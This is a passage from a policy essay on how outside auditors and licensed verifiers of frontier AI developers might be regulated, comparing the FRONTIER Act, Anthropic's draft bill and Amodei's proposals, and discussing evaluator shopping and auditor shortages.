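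The accounting board is an imperfect model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that even after the 2002 reforms, financial auditing has struggled with conflicts of interest and a focus on procedure that can miss larger problems. Audit firms can also game inspections. In 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, $50 million after senior staff used stolen information about which audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG auditors had also cheated on training exams, some by sharing answers. An overseer of AI auditors would have to keep secret which audits it will inspect, and check the substance of the work as well as the paperwork.

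Financial auditors also face an "expectations gap", because the public believes an audit guarantees there was no fraud, while auditors promise less than that. The gap could be wider in AI, because a company could truthfully advertise that it had passed an independent audit even if the audit was at the first level and could not have detected deliberate concealment. Printing the level beside the result would help, as long as journalists and buyers repeated the level too.

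### Licensed private verifiers

The government could also license private organisations to judge AI developers. Fathom, a non-profit funded by philanthropists, has promoted this idea for several years. It supported an early version in California's SB 813, under which the state would have designated private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. That protection would have made a certificate more valuable and so increased the reward for finding a lenient certifier.

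In July 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a federal version, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its two requirements apply to developers of different sizes.

Large developers would need an annual compliance audit. A developer counts as large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. As in the Illinois audit, the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor needs relevant competence but not a licence. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

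Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the framework is good enough, so a company could no longer pass by promising little. It would report at least every six months and send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit the text first, the way Anthropic edited METR's summary for the Mythos 5.1 system card.

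To get a licence as a verifier, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods. The Commerce Department must revoke the licence if the verifier loses its independence, departs seriously from its plan or lets its methods become obsolete. It must also revoke the licence if a model the verifier approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make.

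Fathom praised this design because competing verifiers can improve their methods while all remain answerable to one public standard. It argued that a law specifying the tests would soon be out of date. It also wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

Making verifiers accountable for results should discourage leniency, but catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could keep its licence for years. And because a verifier isn't blamed for a weakness it has already reported, it may list every weakness it can think of, leaving the developer to guess which ones matter. The standard is also hard to apply. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so two honest verifiers who agree about the danger could still reach different verdicts because they disagree about how much good the model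 will do.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry critics objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June discussion draft. Cost is unlikely to be the main difficulty for the largest developers. Three annual audits at $1 million each would equal 0.03% of the $10 billion in spending that puts a company in the top group. Confidentiality is a better objection, because a verifier that sees several developers' secrets could attract thieves. The June draft would also have shielded verifiers from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. That might attract more organisations to the work, but it would remove one of the penalties for doing it badly.

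The bill would stop states from imposing their own audit requirements on developers for catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets, so the first Illinois audits might never take place. The House referred the bill to its Committee on Energy and Commerce on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there.

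### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's plan

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill also relied on outside evaluators but did not require licences. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to report it.

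| | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: verification | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider judges | Whether the developer followed its own framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | Catastrophic risk from the developer's models and practices |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months | Periodically |
| Who decides that the outsider is qualified | The developer, within general rules on competence | The Commerce Department, through licences | The outsider, which then registers |
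| Rules on payment | The developer may pay, but not according to the result | The Commerce Department sets rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding | The developer may pay, but not according to the result |

In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticised the draft for letting evaluators certify themselves and for never allowing the Commerce Department to set standards for them. He quoted Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who expected auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The evaluators' findings would also carry little weight, because the department could block a model only by making its own case to a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators.

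Anthropic called the proposals sensible and said it had been advocating them since June. After the criticism, it promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*), but the wording it singled out concerned state laws, not evaluators. Hashim thought the draft handled company security and the risks of automating AI research better than the FRONTIER Act did.

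There is also a serious argument against letting the government control evaluators' licences. The Commerce Department suspended one of Anthropic's models in June 2026. If the department could also revoke an evaluator's licence, it might press the evaluator to be harsh on a developer the government disliked or lenient with one it favoured. Anthropic's draft would protect against this by limiting the department's power, but it would do little to prevent evaluators from being too friendly to developers. Public criteria and a right to appeal could limit political pressure while keeping standards in place.

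By late November, Anthropic's chief executive was asking for more, setting out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They include testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the essay's call for mandatory testing by government agencies "and/or third-party organizations they license". Embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a dangerous model through a defined administrative process designed to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

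The plan is much closer to the FRONTIER Act than to the leaked draft, at least on licences. But the outline leaves open the choices that matter most for independence, such as who assigns an evaluator to a developer. If agencies did all the testing, developers could not choose a lenient tester, but one agency's mistake would affect every model.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, had questioned whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason for Congress to write the details itself,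 but it doesn't make licensed testing a bad idea. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, though one academic told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation they passed.

### Few licences or many lenient graders

Strict licensing can leave a country with only a handful of evaluators, while open entry lets developers look for a lenient one. Suppose a developer has a serious weakness, and each evaluator independently has a 20% chance of passing the developer anyway. If the developer can find out which evaluators would pass it, the chance that at least one would is 49% with three evaluators and 89% with ten. If a regulator assigns the evaluator at random, the chance of a pass is 20% however many there are.

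More evaluators therefore do harm in this example only because the developer chooses among them. If all the evaluators used the same method and always made the same mistakes, the chance of a pass would again be 20%, so the developer would gain nothing by shopping, but a second opinion would also be worthless. Licences that required everyone to use the same tests would reduce shopping partly by causing evaluators to make the same mistakes.

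The FRONTIER Act does better here because each verifier proposes its own methods, so their errors may differ. But the developer still chooses among the licensed verifiers, which gives each a reason to be slightly more lenient than its competitors. Becker and Milbourn's findings on Fitch suggest that this could lower standards even among established firms. The Commerce Department could prevent this by assigning verifiers, or at least by making developers disclose which verifiers they approached and why they rejected any of them.

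Anthropic's draft takes the opposite approach and leaves entry open. This would help new evaluators get started, and some might be better than the established ones. But buyers could not easily tell a good new evaluator from a careless one, and developers would have little reason to help them. The Illinois law would have the same problem if developers could satisfy it by hiring any firm that called itself independent. New York City's experience suggests that officials can't be relied on to notice when an evaluator is careless.

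Licensing is less effective when few organisations hold licences. The collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, in 2002 left four large accounting firms instead of five. If only two organisations could verify a frontier developer, revoking one's licence would give the other a monopoly, and the Commerce Department might tolerate poor work to avoid that. The FRONTIER Act requires an annual report to Congress on the state of the verifier market and the verifiers' independence, which would at least expose the problem.

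The Act allows expert panels to advise the department on granting and revoking licences, and these experts could also protect the firms already in the market. In such a small field, many of the best candidates will work for a verifier, have worked for one or hope to. The department could include people from accounting, aviation and computer security, who know how audits fail and have less to gain from keeping newcomers out.

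### More audits than auditors

A law can create immediate demand for audits, but training auditors takes years. If nine developers each needed two assessments a year, and each assessment took ten specialists four months (invented figures), the work would require 60 people full time. A few hundred people now do all the specialised testing of frontier models, and some of them would be ineligible because they own shares in a developer or recently left one. The field could probably audit the largest companies, but not every company that builds on their models.

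If demand for qualified auditors exceeds supply, developers may hire firms that know how to audit but not how to test AI. The FRONTIER Act's compliance auditors need only have experience of employing or contracting with technical experts, so a large accounting firm could qualify by bringing in a few specialists. Brundage and colleagues recommend such partnerships, with one lead auditor responsible for the whole result. They could work well if the specialists decide what to test, but if the accountants decide, the audit may concentrate on whatever is easiest to document, such as whether managers signed the required forms.

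The Act handles the shortage differently for its two requirements. Compliance audits would begin a year after the law passed, whether or not there were enough good auditors. The verification requirement would begin a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first verifier able to take a client. Developers would therefore not be required to hire a verifier before one was available, but every very large developer might have to hire the same one. If the year began only after the third licence, some audits would start later, but the department could dismiss a bad verifier and developers would still have others to hire.
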